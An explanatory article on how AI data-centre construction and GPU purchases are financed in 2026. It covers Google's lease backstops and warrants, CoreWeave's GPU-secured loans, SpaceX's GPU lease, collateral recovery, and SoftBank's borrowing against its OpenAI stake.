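Hut 8 borrowed over 50% more per megawatt than TeraWulf and still got an investment-grade rating. Its bonds last about as long as the Google-backed lease, so the rent can repay more of the debt before the bonds mature. TeraWulf will have to refinance most of its debt in 2030. Market conditions changed between the two bond sales, so we can't attribute the whole difference in interest rates, about 1.6 percentage points, to Google's longer promise and the later maturity, but the difference in ratings suggests that both matter.

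A developer can face high borrowing costs even with a rich tenant. In September 2026 CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer bond investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

### Why landlords pay in shares

Google received warrants in return for its support. Warrants are rights to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price, and Google's let it buy about 14 per cent of TeraWulf and 5.4 per cent of Cipher. It can buy the TeraWulf shares for one cent each, so they are nearly free.

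TeraWulf, the landlord, paid for Google's guarantee even though the tenant's credit was the problem, because TeraWulf needed to borrow and could not do so cheaply against Fluidstack's promise alone. It paid in shares because it had little cash to spare from construction. Existing shareholders give up part of the company, but the rest should be worth more if Google's guarantee makes the project possible.

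Google can exercise the TeraWulf warrants it received for its guarantee even if the guarantee never takes effect. The exercise period starts when the lease begins or on an agreed completion deadline, whichever comes first, and runs until August 2030. Until the lease begins, the lenders hold the warrants as security, so they would have the first claim on them if the building never opened.

The table compares estimates of the warrants' cost and the interest they saved. It uses share prices from 4 November 2026 (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*) and the 205-basis-point gap between Google-backed bonds and bonds for data centres let to CoreWeave. The TeraWulf column covers only the first two buildings.

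| | TeraWulf | Cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Rent backed by Google | $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Shares Google can buy | 41 million | 24 million |
| Value of those shares | $494 million | $159 million |
| Interest saved each year | $37 million | $29 million |
| Years of savings needed to cover the cost | 13 | 5.5 |

On these figures, Cipher's warrants cost roughly what it would save over a five-year bond, while TeraWulf's cost far more than it would save. The calculation leaves out a benefit that may be larger. Without Google's support, investors might have refused to lend so much against Fluidstack's lease at any reasonable rate, and TeraWulf might then have had to sell even more shares to pay for the buildings. Google's support also lasts beyond 2030, so it should help with the refinancing.

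The warrants' value moves with the share price, so it was uncertain from the start. A company that owes warrants records a gain when its shares fall, because the shares it must hand over are worth less. TeraWulf reported a gain of about $728 million on warrants in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026). Reiner (2026) reports in *Cipher Q3 Profit Rests on $127M Google Warrant Gain* that Cipher gained $127.2 million on Google's warrants and would have lost money without that gain. Neither gain brings in any cash for the lenders.

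### Google's support for Anthropic in Kentucky

In its newer deal, TeraWulf is renting a 401 MW campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, directly to Anthropic under 20-year leases worth about $19 billion, or $2.4 million per MW a year. That is a third more than Fluidstack pays at Lake Mariner. If Anthropic defaults after a lease begins, Google must take over the lease or make a termination payment that reduces the debt. Griffin reports that TeraWulf can recover the cost of this support from Anthropic. A developer with a site that a large AI lab wants may no longer have to give up its shares to make the tenant creditworthy.

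Google's support here begins only when the last data hall under each lease is ready, which may be later than lenders expect. Deliveries to Anthropic run from late 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, so Anthropic could be occupying three-quarters of a building and paying rent on it before Google's support begins.

The support also ends if Anthropic earns certain investment-grade ratings. Lenders would then have a more creditworthy tenant, but they would lose a guarantor whose credit is much stronger than the minimum investment grade. If Anthropic's rating later fell, they would face a higher risk of default without that guarantor.

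TeraWulf's shares fell 4 per cent on 4 November 2026, the day it announced Google's support. Cipher's fell 18 per cent and those of IREN, another former miner, fell 9 per cent. Moadel suggests that Google's promise limited TeraWulf's fall, but Cipher and IREN may have fallen further because their development projects are in Texas, where the governor-elect had pledged a moratorium on data centres.

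TeraWulf now plans to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds for the campus and put in about $1 billion of its own money, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026).

### Nvidia as tenant, guarantor and customer

The simplest of the three ways Nvidia supports data-centre borrowing is to rent the building itself. It does this at Tract's two Nevada sites, where repayment of the bonds depends on Nvidia's rent, with no neocloud in between.

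In late 2025 Nvidia told investors that it, too, had guaranteed a partner's lease payments. Its maximum exposure was $860 million, which falls as the partner pays its rent. To protect Nvidia, the partner put $470 million in escrow, an account held by a third party. Google took payment in shares, whose value depends on the landlord doing well, whereas this cash would cover more than half of Nvidia's largest possible loss. But a tenant able to lock up $470 million in cash could have offered much of it to its landlord as a deposit.

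The third way is to promise to buy unsold computing capacity. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia, initially worth $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave does not sell to other customers until April 2032. The promise gives CoreWeave a minimum level of demand, which helps it pay its landlords and equipment lenders. However, Nvidia owes the money to CoreWeave, in return for a working service. If CoreWeave stopped operating, its landlords could not simply bill Nvidia for the rent.

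A slump that left many GPUs idle would also trigger Nvidia's promises together, obliging it to buy unsold capacity just as its own chip sales were falling. Google would face part of the same problem because it sells TPUs and cloud computing, but it could also draw on its large advertising business.

Some lenders are still waiting for Nvidia's support to become a firm contract. A $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore depends on an Nvidia agreement to buy unsold capacity, but *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the two sides had not finished its terms by 5 December 2026. Nvidia was also due to provide $1 billion to the neocloud Nscale around 16 November, but nearly three weeks later there was no confirmation that it had paid.

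## How can GPUs secure a loan?

Google's backstops help developers pay for buildings, but the servers inside an AI data centre cost about twice as much as the building and its power infrastructure. A REIT can own very little of that equipment, so a neocloud usually puts it in a special-purpose vehicle and borrows against it separately. The loan is usually a delayed-draw term loan (DDTL), which lenders commit to in full at the start and pay out in stages as the servers arrive.

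GPUs are awkward collateral because they age quickly and unpredictably and earn nothing without electricity and cooling. Lenders therefore take security over the customer's contract and the data-centre lease as well as the servers.

### What the lenders hold

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed on 15 May, covers a $3.1 billion loan known as DDTL 5.0. The borrower is CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, a vehicle that CoreWeave owns through a chain of holding companies. The vehicle has contracts to supply computing to two customers. CoreWeave withheld their names but described them in its announcement as large companies without investment-grade ratings.

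CoreWeave had signed at least one of these contracts itself and then assigned it to the vehicle, so that the customer would pay the vehicle. It can also assign part of a contract. For another CoreWeave loan, the lenders' security includes the company's March 2025 agreement with OpenAI, but only the part covering an order called Phoenix 1 and any later orders that meet set conditions. Contracts with one customer can therefore secure several loans, each backed by different orders and servers.

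The DDTL 5.0 lenders have the first claim on nearly everything the vehicle and its subsidiaries own, including the servers, the customer contracts and the bank accounts. Their security also covers the shares in the vehicle and any of four data-centre leases and licences that CoreWeave has assigned to the vehicle. CoreWeave also guarantees the loan, so lenders can claim any shortfall from it if the vehicle cannot repay. CoreWeave gave similar support for its first loan of this kind, in its *Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2023), and again in May 2024.

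### Drawing the money

The vehicle can borrow against a batch of servers once it meets these conditions:

1. The vehicle or one of its subsidiaries owns the servers.
2. The supplier has delivered them to the data centre or somewhere close by.
3. The hall that will house them has power, and the site has contracted for enough electricity to last the whole customer contract.
4. The required insurance is in force.

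It then gives five business days' notice, listing the servers, the purchase orders and the revenue it expects from the customer.

The loan covers 71.42 per cent (the advance rate) of the cost of buying and installing the servers, plus the loan's own fees. If the vehicle draws the full $3.1 billion, the equipment could cost about $4.3 billion, of which CoreWeave would have to provide about $1.2 billion. CoreWeave can also buy servers with its own cash, start using them, and sell them to the vehicle within six months at cost less depreciation.

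Advance rates vary with the customer, even when the chips are similar. In an earlier CoreWeave loan, DDTL 2.1, lenders advanced 90 per cent against one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75 per cent against another, reportedly OpenAI's, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In November 2026 CoreWeave told investors its next loan would cover more than 90 per cent of the cost of the equipment.

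The power condition means that lenders do not pay for servers that cannot yet run. DDTL 5.0 therefore needs no large fund to cover interest during construction, unlike the Ellendale bonds. The vehicle pays full interest only on what it has drawn, and 0.5 per cent a year on the rest. But it had to draw the money by 30 September 2026. Unless lenders extended that deadline, CoreWeave had to find other funding for servers in any hall that got power later.

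### Repayment, cash traps and default

DDTL 5.0 charges 4.5 percentage points above the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR), the main American benchmark for floating-rate loans. The vehicle pays interest monthly. It started repaying principal by October 2026, on a monthly schedule that runs until November 2031. Customers' payments go into an account from which the vehicle pays, in order:

1. running costs, including data-centre rent and electricity;
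2. fees owed to the banks that administer the loan;
3. interest, then principal;
4. any top-up the reserve account needs;
5. after a serious breach of a customer contract, a cash trap;
6. CoreWeave's management fee and other remaining costs;
7. payments to CoreWeave as owner.

The landlord is paid before the GPU lenders, who need the servers to stay where they are. This helps the people who lent against the building, because the rent repays them.

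The reserve must hold the next three months' interest and one month's principal. If the loan were fully drawn and the vehicle repaid it evenly, the reserve would be roughly $115 million. By comparison, the Ellendale vehicle's two reserve accounts started with nearly two years' interest.

A cash trap begins if a serious breach would allow the customer or the vehicle to end the contract. Surplus money then stays in a locked account until the problem is resolved. This money does not automatically go towards repaying the loan, and DDTL 5.0 has no routine cash sweep, which would use surplus income to repay debt early. In normal months, the surplus goes to CoreWeave. Large sums from selling servers, insurance claims or a customer's compensation payments must go towards the debt, reducing the last instalments first.

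Each month, lenders also check the debt service coverage ratio for the previous three months. If it is too low, CoreWeave can contribute cash that counts as income. After a default, overdue amounts carry two percentage points of extra interest, and lenders can demand repayment of the whole loan. If they do so within three years of signing, the vehicle also owes a premium. In the first year, that premium is the present value of the interest the lenders would have earned until 2031.

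CoreWeave runs the vehicle under a management agreement, so lenders who used the share pledge to take it over would need someone to run it.

### The market since 2023

CoreWeave announced its first big loan secured by GPUs, for $2.3 billion, in August 2023. The effective interest rate, including fees, was about 15 per cent a year. Lenders had almost no experience of GPUs as collateral, and CoreWeave was a young private company.

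By March 2026 CoreWeave could borrow much more cheaply. Its DDTL 4.0 loan raised $8.5 billion, and Moody's rated the loan A3, four notches above junk, although CoreWeave itself had a junk rating. CoreWeave called it the first investment-grade loan of its kind. Contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion backed the loan, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). CoreWeave pays a fixed rate of about 5.9 per cent on part of the loan and 2.25 points over SOFR on another part, according to Converge Digest.

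CoreWeave does not guarantee DDTL 4.0, so the lenders have no claim on the parent company, yet they accepted a lower rate. A guarantee from a junk-rated company would have added little to the contract with Meta. To protect the lenders if CoreWeave goes bankrupt, a second cash trap keeps surplus cash in the vehicle.

DDTL 5.0, which followed in May, had weaker customers and a rating below investment grade, so it needed the guarantee and carried twice the spread. It was also the first GPU-backed loan that a wide group of investors could buy and trade, according to *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised CoreWeave. Smaller neoclouds have followed, including Lambda, which raised $1.0 billion in October 2026 with a rating of Baa1, one notch below DDTL 4.0's.

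Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, told Fortune (2026) in April that each of CoreWeave's loans had brought better rates and ratings than the last, and that creditors were growing more comfortable with neoclouds. That improvement ended a month later with DDTL 5.0, which had weaker customers, and by December 2026 lenders were also charging more for loans backed by Meta's contracts. CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion that month against servers for Meta at 3 percentage points over SOFR, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). That is 0.75 points more than it paid in March on a loan against the same customer, or about $33 million a year. Lenders also paid 98.75 cents for each dollar of debt, which raises their return.

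At the higher price, investors offered to lend CoreWeave about twice as much as it sought. 金融界 puts orders at more than $10 billion, while EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports more than $8 billion.

| | DDTL 4.0 | DDTL 5.0 | December loan | SpaceX lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed or priced | March 2026 | May 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
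| Amount financed | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $4.35 billion | up to $43.6 billion |
| Whose payments repay it | Meta | Two customers below investment grade | Meta | SpaceX |
| Rate | SOFR + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | SOFR + 4.5 points | SOFR + 3 points | about 8.28% fixed |
| Length | 6 years | 5.5 years | 6 years | just under 5 years per batch |

CoreWeave told investors to expect a yield of 7 to 7.5 per cent on the December loan. Meta's own five-year bonds pay 5.85 per cent, while CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded 17.9 per cent in late November. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the loan is therefore priced close to Meta's credit, although Meta has to pay only for computing that CoreWeave delivers. Take-or-pay contracts do not remove the risk that CoreWeave fails to deliver, because the customer has to pay for capacity only once it is available.

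The objection is strongest before the servers are running. If the December loan has the same drawing conditions as DDTL 5.0, lenders will advance little money until a hall has power, by which point one of the most likely causes of delay is gone. The lenders still need CoreWeave, or someone else, to keep the service working for six years. By late November CoreWeave had not disclosed any cash trap, refund or cancelled contract.

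### A loan that outlasts its contracts

The loans before August 2026 relied on customer contracts that lasted at least as long as the debt. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion DDTL 5.5 loan runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Global Data Center Hub reports in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) that JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged the loan. CoreWeave says the customers include AI, financial and technology companies.

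On its November call, CoreWeave said it was charging more than $40 million per MW a year for shorter contracts, compared with $20–25 million for four- and five-year ones. At the higher rate, income could repay the debt on a set of servers within about a year. But if DDTL 5.5 has the same payment order as DDTL 5.0, most of the surplus will go to CoreWeave each month and the debt will fall only on schedule, so lenders will still be owed money when the average contract ends.

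Suppose, as an invented example, that a vehicle owns $1,000 million of servers, enough for 25 MW at $40 million per MW. It has borrowed $700 million at 8 per cent and repays the principal evenly over five years, so after three years it still owes $280 million. In the fourth year, it must pay lenders about $157 million and spend perhaps $95 million on space, electricity and upkeep. The lenders are therefore relying on the servers to earn about $250 million that year, or $10 million per MW.

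That is about half of what CoreWeave now charges on long contracts and a quarter of its price for short ones. Rental prices have fallen about this far before. Renting an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, cost around $8 an hour during that year's shortage and $2 to $3 in 2025. After a similar fall, servers that rent for $40 million per MW would earn $10–15 million, just enough to cover the vehicle's payments. Servers that rent for $20–25 million would earn less than $10 million, and the vehicle would miss payments unless CoreWeave covered the gap under its guarantee.

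### What GPUs are worth as they age

If the contract fails, lenders depend on the value of the servers. Suppose a vehicle buys GPUs for $1 billion with a $700 million loan and repays it evenly over 54 months. The table shows the outstanding loan as a share of the GPUs' value at the end of each year. In the third column, the GPUs lose the same amount of value each year for six years, following the depreciation method in CoreWeave's loan agreement. In the last two columns, they lose a fixed share of their remaining value each year.

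| End of year | Loan outstanding | Six-year straight line | Value falls 35% a year | Value falls 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $544 million | 65% | 84% | 99% |
| 2 | $389 million | 58% | 92% | 129% |
| 3 | $233 million | 47% | 85% | 140% |
| 4 | $78 million | 23% | 44% | 85% |

A figure above 100 per cent means that selling the GPUs would not repay the loan, even if the sale cost nothing. On these terms, the GPUs cover the debt throughout if their value falls by no more than about 37 per cent a year. People could easily and reasonably disagree over whether the annual fall will be 35 or 45 per cent, but the difference determines whether lenders have enough collateral for most of the loan's life.

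Lending more because the customer is more creditworthy widens the gap between the loan and the GPUs' value. If the vehicle borrowed 90 per cent of the cost and repaid it over the same 54 months, the loan would exceed the GPUs' value at the end of each of the first three years, even if the GPUs lost only 35 per cent of their value a year. After the second year, the loan would be 118 per cent of their value. Lenders who advance that much against a Meta contract are relying on Meta's payments, and selling the GPUs would cover only part of the debt.

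Companies disagree about how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half. In November of that year, the investor Michael Burry argued that AI chips are useful for only two or three years and that large technology companies were therefore understating their costs. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, replied that when the contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company rented them to a new customer at about 95 per cent of the old price. He added that its A100s, a chip from 2020, were fully booked.

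Intrator has an interest in chips lasting a long time, but the higher prices CoreWeave charged in late 2026 support his view. They show that demand for computing was strong, and when capacity is short, customers will pay for older chips too. However, older chips lose value when a data centre has no spare power. A newer chip does more work with the same electricity, so the owner may do better to replace GPUs that still work.

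The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a GPU can run for six years and still lose 35 per cent of its value every year, leaving it worth about 8 per cent of its price at the end. An accountant who spreads the cost over six years may be right about how long the GPU will work. But after three years, its market value would be only 27 per cent of its price, compared with 50 per cent in the accounts. A lender who has to sell the GPU at that point needs to know its market value.

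There is little evidence of GPUs' market value. Rental prices are the best guide, but they are for GPUs that are already installed and working. Sales of thousands of used servers at once are rare, and buyers and sellers seldom publish their prices.

### SpaceX's lease

SpaceX, which now sells AI computing as well as rocket launches, has chosen to lease GPUs instead of taking out a loan. A company managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy up to $51.3 billion of GPU equipment and rent it to SpaceX, according to SpaceX's 4 December filing (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*).

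SpaceX pays 15 per cent of the cost of each batch before the lessor buys it, or about $7.7 billion in all. The lessor finances the other $43.6 billion, which SpaceX repays in 19 equal quarterly instalments, plus interest at about 8.28 per cent. If every batch were running, the first quarter's rent would be about $3.2 billion, with $2.3 billion of principal and $0.9 billion of interest. Interest over the whole lease would total about $9 billion.

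*SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the deal as larger than an earlier $44 billion financing involving Apollo and Goldman Sachs. The two are probably the same deal, since the lessor has to finance 85 per cent of the $51.3 billion, or about $44 billion. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* that the money is for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and that BlackRock is among the financiers.

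The terms became stricter in the autumn. Morningstar's Zack Miller (2026) reports in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* that SpaceX had announced a $40 billion version in October, calling it the largest committed GPU financing ever. At that point, SpaceX was to pay nothing in advance and repay one-twentieth of the cost each quarter. If GPUs lose 35 per cent of their value a year, the debt after one year would be 103 per cent of their value with the 15 per cent payment, compared with 123 per cent on the October terms.

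Even so, the GPUs alone would not cover the debt for most of the lease.

| End of year | Share of cost still owed | Debt as share of value, falling 35% a year | Debt as share of value, falling 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 103% | 122% |
| 2 | 49% | 116% | 163% |
| 3 | 31% | 114% | 188% |
| 4 | 13% | 75% | 147% |

The financiers are therefore relying mainly on SpaceX for repayment. The lease is a "hell-or-high-water" lease, which requires SpaceX to pay whatever happens, reportedly even if the equipment fails. CoreWeave's lenders have no such promise from Meta, whose payments depend on a working service. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the full rent, though that revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and existing equipment.

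SpaceX can buy the equipment for a nominal sum at the end of each lease, and if it leaves early, it owes the outstanding balance plus a penalty. American commercial law generally treats such an arrangement as a loan secured by the equipment, whatever the contract calls it. If SpaceX went bankrupt, a true owner could expect its property back or its rent in full, but a secured lender might have to accept the value of the GPUs and claim the rest as an unsecured creditor.

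### What could lenders recover from seized GPUs?

If a borrower defaults, its lenders would do best to leave the servers in place and find another customer, so CoreWeave's lenders want the data-centre leases as well as the equipment. AI companies in 2026 would pay a good deal for a hall full of working GPUs with electricity already connected.

To keep the data-centre space, the lender must go on paying the landlord. CoreWeave's leases run for 12 to 15 years, much longer than the loans, so a lender that took over a lease might commit itself to many years of rent on a building it needs for only two or three. The landlord would have a strong bargaining position. It could offer a short extension, or evict the lender and let the space to a tenant with newer servers.

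GPUs are worth much less without a site, because a buyer needs a hall with enough power and the right cooling, and such halls are already scarce. Many recent servers use liquid cooling and cannot simply go into an older building. The lenders would have to pay to remove, test and transport the GPUs, and American export rules limit which foreign buyers could take them. Meanwhile, the GPUs would lose about 3.5 per cent of their value each month if they fall 35 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent a month if they fall 45 per cent a year.

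Suppose the customer in the $700 million loan example stops paying after two years, when lenders are owed $389 million. Seizing and selling the GPUs takes six months, and buyers want a 20 per cent discount because the sale is large and forced. If GPU values fall by 35 per cent a year, the sale raises about $272 million, or 70 per cent of the debt. If they fall by 45 per cent a year, it raises about $180 million, or 46 per cent. Unpaid interest and legal costs would reduce both figures.

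A guarantee from the parent company, CoreWeave, would let lenders claim whatever they were still owed from it. But a customer's failure could easily hurt CoreWeave too, and the lenders would share what was left with its other unsecured creditors. DDTL 4.0's lenders do not have such a guarantee. If a slump in demand had caused the default, other lenders might also be selling GPUs, which would push prices down further.

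SpaceX's leased GPUs will sit in data centres that it selects and has not yet named, so a lessor without rights over those buildings would have to remove its equipment to sell it. Some lenders also worried that SpaceX might send the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them, according to Morales (2026) in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*. The lease may not contain a written promise to keep them on Earth.

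## How are shares used as security?

GPUs lose much of their value when lenders take them out of a working data centre. Lenders can avoid removing them if they also hold a pledge over the shares of the special-purpose vehicle that owns the project, because they can then sell or take over the whole company.

Investors also borrow against shares in AI companies that rent data centres. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has borrowed $10 billion against its stake in OpenAI. Such shares give lenders no control over any building, and the share price depends on the AI company's performance.

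### Taking over a vehicle

A mortgage lets lenders sell the land and the building. In New York they have to sue first, which can take years, while Texas allows a sale on 21 days' notice. In either state, the buyer may still have to persuade the utility, the builders and the local authorities to transfer their contracts and permits. If lenders sell the vehicle's shares instead, the vehicle remains a party to all its contracts and only its owner changes.

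The sale follows Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on secured lending that every American state has adopted:

1. After a default, the lenders' agent can usually vote the shares and replace the vehicle's managers.
2. The agent notifies the owner, any guarantor and other creditors with a recorded claim on the shares. Ten days' notice is normally enough.
3. The agent sells the shares, at auction or privately. Every aspect of the sale must be commercially reasonable.
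4. At a public auction the lenders can bid too, and can pay by cancelling debt instead of handing over cash. They generally cannot buy in a private sale, because a vehicle's shares have no market price.
5. The proceeds pay the costs of the sale, then the debt, then any junior claims on the shares. The old owner receives whatever is left.

The owner can stop the process by repaying the debt and costs before the sale. Lenders can also offer to keep the shares and cancel the whole debt, and the owner then has 20 days to object. None of this normally requires a court. However, lenders selling a large vehicle usually advertise the sale for several weeks, because a court could later hold them liable for a careless sale at too low a price.

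The new owner takes on the vehicle's problems, such as unpaid builders, along with its contracts. The lease or power contract may treat a change of owner as a transfer that needs consent. If the holding company that owns the shares goes bankrupt, the sale stops automatically until the bankruptcy court allows it to continue, so lenders have reason to want the holding company to be bankruptcy-remote too.

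Bondholders who lend to the vehicle usually have both a mortgage and a share pledge, while lenders to a developer's holding company often have only the shares. ArentFox Schiff describes such lenders taking security over the holding company's stakes in several project companies and relying on the cash those companies pay it after making their own debt payments.

A stake like this can lose its value quickly. The hypothetical 100 MW data centre cost $1,200 million, and its vehicle borrowed $1,020 million. If the building is worth what it cost, the vehicle's shares are worth $180 million. Suppose the holding company borrows $90 million against them. A 10 per cent fall in the building's value would cut the shares' value to $60 million, less than the holding company's loan, and a 15 per cent fall would leave them worthless.

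Holding-company lenders may also have to deal with the vehicle's lenders before they can take control of the vehicle. In 2010 a New York court blocked investors from foreclosing on the ownership of Stuyvesant Town, a Manhattan apartment complex, until they had repaid a senior mortgage of more than $3 billion.

### How a margin loan works

A margin loan is secured on shares, and lenders can demand more security if the share price falls. SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) describes the company's usual method, in which a subsidiary borrows 20–40 per cent of the shares' initial value and the lenders have no claim on SoftBank itself.

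Suppose an investor borrows $10 billion against shares worth $30 billion, a loan-to-value ratio of 33 per cent, and lenders can make a margin call when the ratio reaches 50 per cent. That happens if the shares fall by a third, to $20 billion. To return to 33 per cent, the investor would have to repay about $3.3 billion or pledge another $10 billion of shares at the new price.

The fall in the shares' value that triggers a margin call is 1 minus the starting loan-to-value ratio divided by the trigger ratio. With a 50 per cent trigger, the shares could fall by 60 per cent before a call if the investor had borrowed 20 per cent of their value, but by only 20 per cent if it had borrowed 40 per cent.

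The table shows what happens if the investor cannot meet the margin call and the lenders have to sell the shares. The last column assumes that a large forced sale brings in 40 per cent less than the shares' stated value.

| Fall in share price | Shares worth | Loan-to-value | Raised in a forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 billion | 33% | $18 billion |
| 20% | $24 billion | 42% | $14.4 billion |
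| One-third | $20 billion | 50% | $12 billion |
| 45% | $16.5 billion | 61% | $9.9 billion |
| 60% | $12 billion | 83% | $7.2 billion |

If lenders could sell the shares at the stated price, the shares would cover the loan until their price had fallen by two-thirds. With the 40 per cent discount, lenders start to lose money after a fall of about 44 per cent, not far beyond the point at which they can first make a margin call.

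### SoftBank's OpenAI loan

SoftBank asked lenders in April 2026 for a $10 billion loan secured by its OpenAI shares, but they could not agree on what the shares were worth. It cut the target to $6 billion in May, and that loan did not close either. In July, SoftBank asked for the full $10 billion again and offered its own guarantee (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*).

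SoftBank's loan secured on OpenAI shares closed on 5 August. According to 金融界's *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026), it lasts two years, and Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and Apollo arranged it. If OpenAI's preferred shares lose a lot of value, the borrower may have to add cash collateral or repay early.

Singh, in *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, reports that SoftBank has not formally pledged its OpenAI shares, although many reports describe them as the collateral. According to Singh, the collateral is the borrower's cash account, and the shares' value only determines when more cash is due. SoftBank's wording is consistent with this: it calls the deal a "financing agreement using OpenAI shares" but describes its borrowing against Arm, the chip designer, as a margin loan. If Singh is right, lenders could not simply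 seize and sell the OpenAI shares after a default. They would take the cash and then claim the rest of the debt from SoftBank.

The table compares the loan with SoftBank's two main margin loans, using values from the end of June 2026. The holdings include shares that do not back any loan.

| | Arm | SoftBank Corp. (Japanese telecoms) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed on a stock market | Yes | Yes | No |
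| Loan | $19.8 billion | $7.4 billion | $10 billion |
| Value of SoftBank's whole holding | $327 billion | $24.5 billion | $89.6 billion |
| Loan as a share of the holding | 6% | 30% | 11% |
| SoftBank liable for the debt | No | No | Yes |

Lenders accepted a much higher ratio on SoftBank Corp. without a guarantee, so the size of the OpenAI loan was probably not their main concern. S&P analyst Makiko Yoshimura considered Arm's credit sound but OpenAI's very fragile, because OpenAI is a start-up facing intense competition.

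The guarantee ties the loan's price to SoftBank's own credit, which S&P rates BB+, one step below investment grade. Credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, give a rough guide to that price. The Next Web reported that, after news of the first proposal, swaps on SoftBank's debt cost about 360 basis points a year. At that spread, a $10 billion loan would cost $360 million a year on top of interest at the benchmark rate. The actual rate could be lower, since the lenders also have the cash account.

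SoftBank leaves margin loans out of its own measure of debt when the lenders have no claim on the group. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* reports that this measure gave a loan-to-value ratio of 17 per cent at the end of March, while S&P, which counts those loans, estimated 33 per cent. SoftBank would find it harder to justify leaving out the OpenAI loan, because it has to repay that loan if the borrower cannot.

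By 28 August SoftBank was seeking another $10 billion loan against its OpenAI stake, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reports that SoftBank signed a two-year, $11.87 billion loan with about 20 banks in September. The September loan may be the one SoftBank was seeking in August, but it is unclear whether OpenAI shares secure any of it.

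SoftBank had bought some of its OpenAI shares with borrowed money. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) announced an unsecured $40 billion loan due on 25 March 2027. Four of that loan's five original lenders also arranged the August loan. Peers, a columnist at The Information, thought SoftBank might well use the new money for its next $10 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, in October.

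### Valuing and selling unlisted shares

Lenders can check the price of a listed share every second, but OpenAI's price changes mainly when it raises money. SoftBank bought OpenAI shares in April, July and October 2026, each time at a valuation of $730 billion before new investment (SoftBank Group, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). SoftBank's recorded gain on its stake was about $45 billion at the end of both June and September. On 14 September, SoftBank's own shares fell by as much as 13 per cent in a sell-off of AI companies (Stanciuc, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, 2026).

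A margin call based on an old price can therefore come too late. If the hypothetical $30 billion stake had lost half its value but was still valued at $30 billion based on the last funding round, the ratio would appear to be 33 per cent when it was actually 67 per cent. A contract can let lenders order a new valuation, but the borrower and lenders may then argue over it when they need a quick answer.

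The Next Web (2026) suggests that lenders hesitated in May because this kind of collateral was new, and that they would lend more freely once OpenAI's shares had a public price. Lenders may instead have doubted that OpenAI was worth what its investors had paid. The July guarantee doesn't show which explanation is right, because it let banks lend without agreeing on the shares' value.

Private shares are also harder to sell because companies commonly restrict who may buy them, and few investors could buy $10 billion worth at short notice without seeing detailed accounts. A stock-market listing, which may not happen until 2027 for OpenAI, would help and would automatically convert its preferred shares into ordinary ones. But large shareholders usually agree not to sell for about six months after a listing, so the price could fall before anyone could sell the pledged shares.

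### Wrong-way risk

A lender faces wrong-way risk when its security loses value in the same events that make the borrower less likely to repay. Suppose a lender relies on an AI company's rent and holds shares in that company as security. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the rent stops and a 10 per cent chance that the shares become nearly worthless. If the two events were unrelated, both would happen in only 1 case in 100. Because one business failure could cause both, the chance of losing both may be close to 1 in 10, and the shares would add very little protection.

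SoftBank has this problem on a large scale because OpenAI is also its tenant. Singh reports that SB Energy, a developer SoftBank controls, is expected to build and own an eight-gigawatt campus in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that SB Energy had not completed any data centres by October and needed $174 billion to deliver on $430 billion of contracts, mostly with OpenAI.

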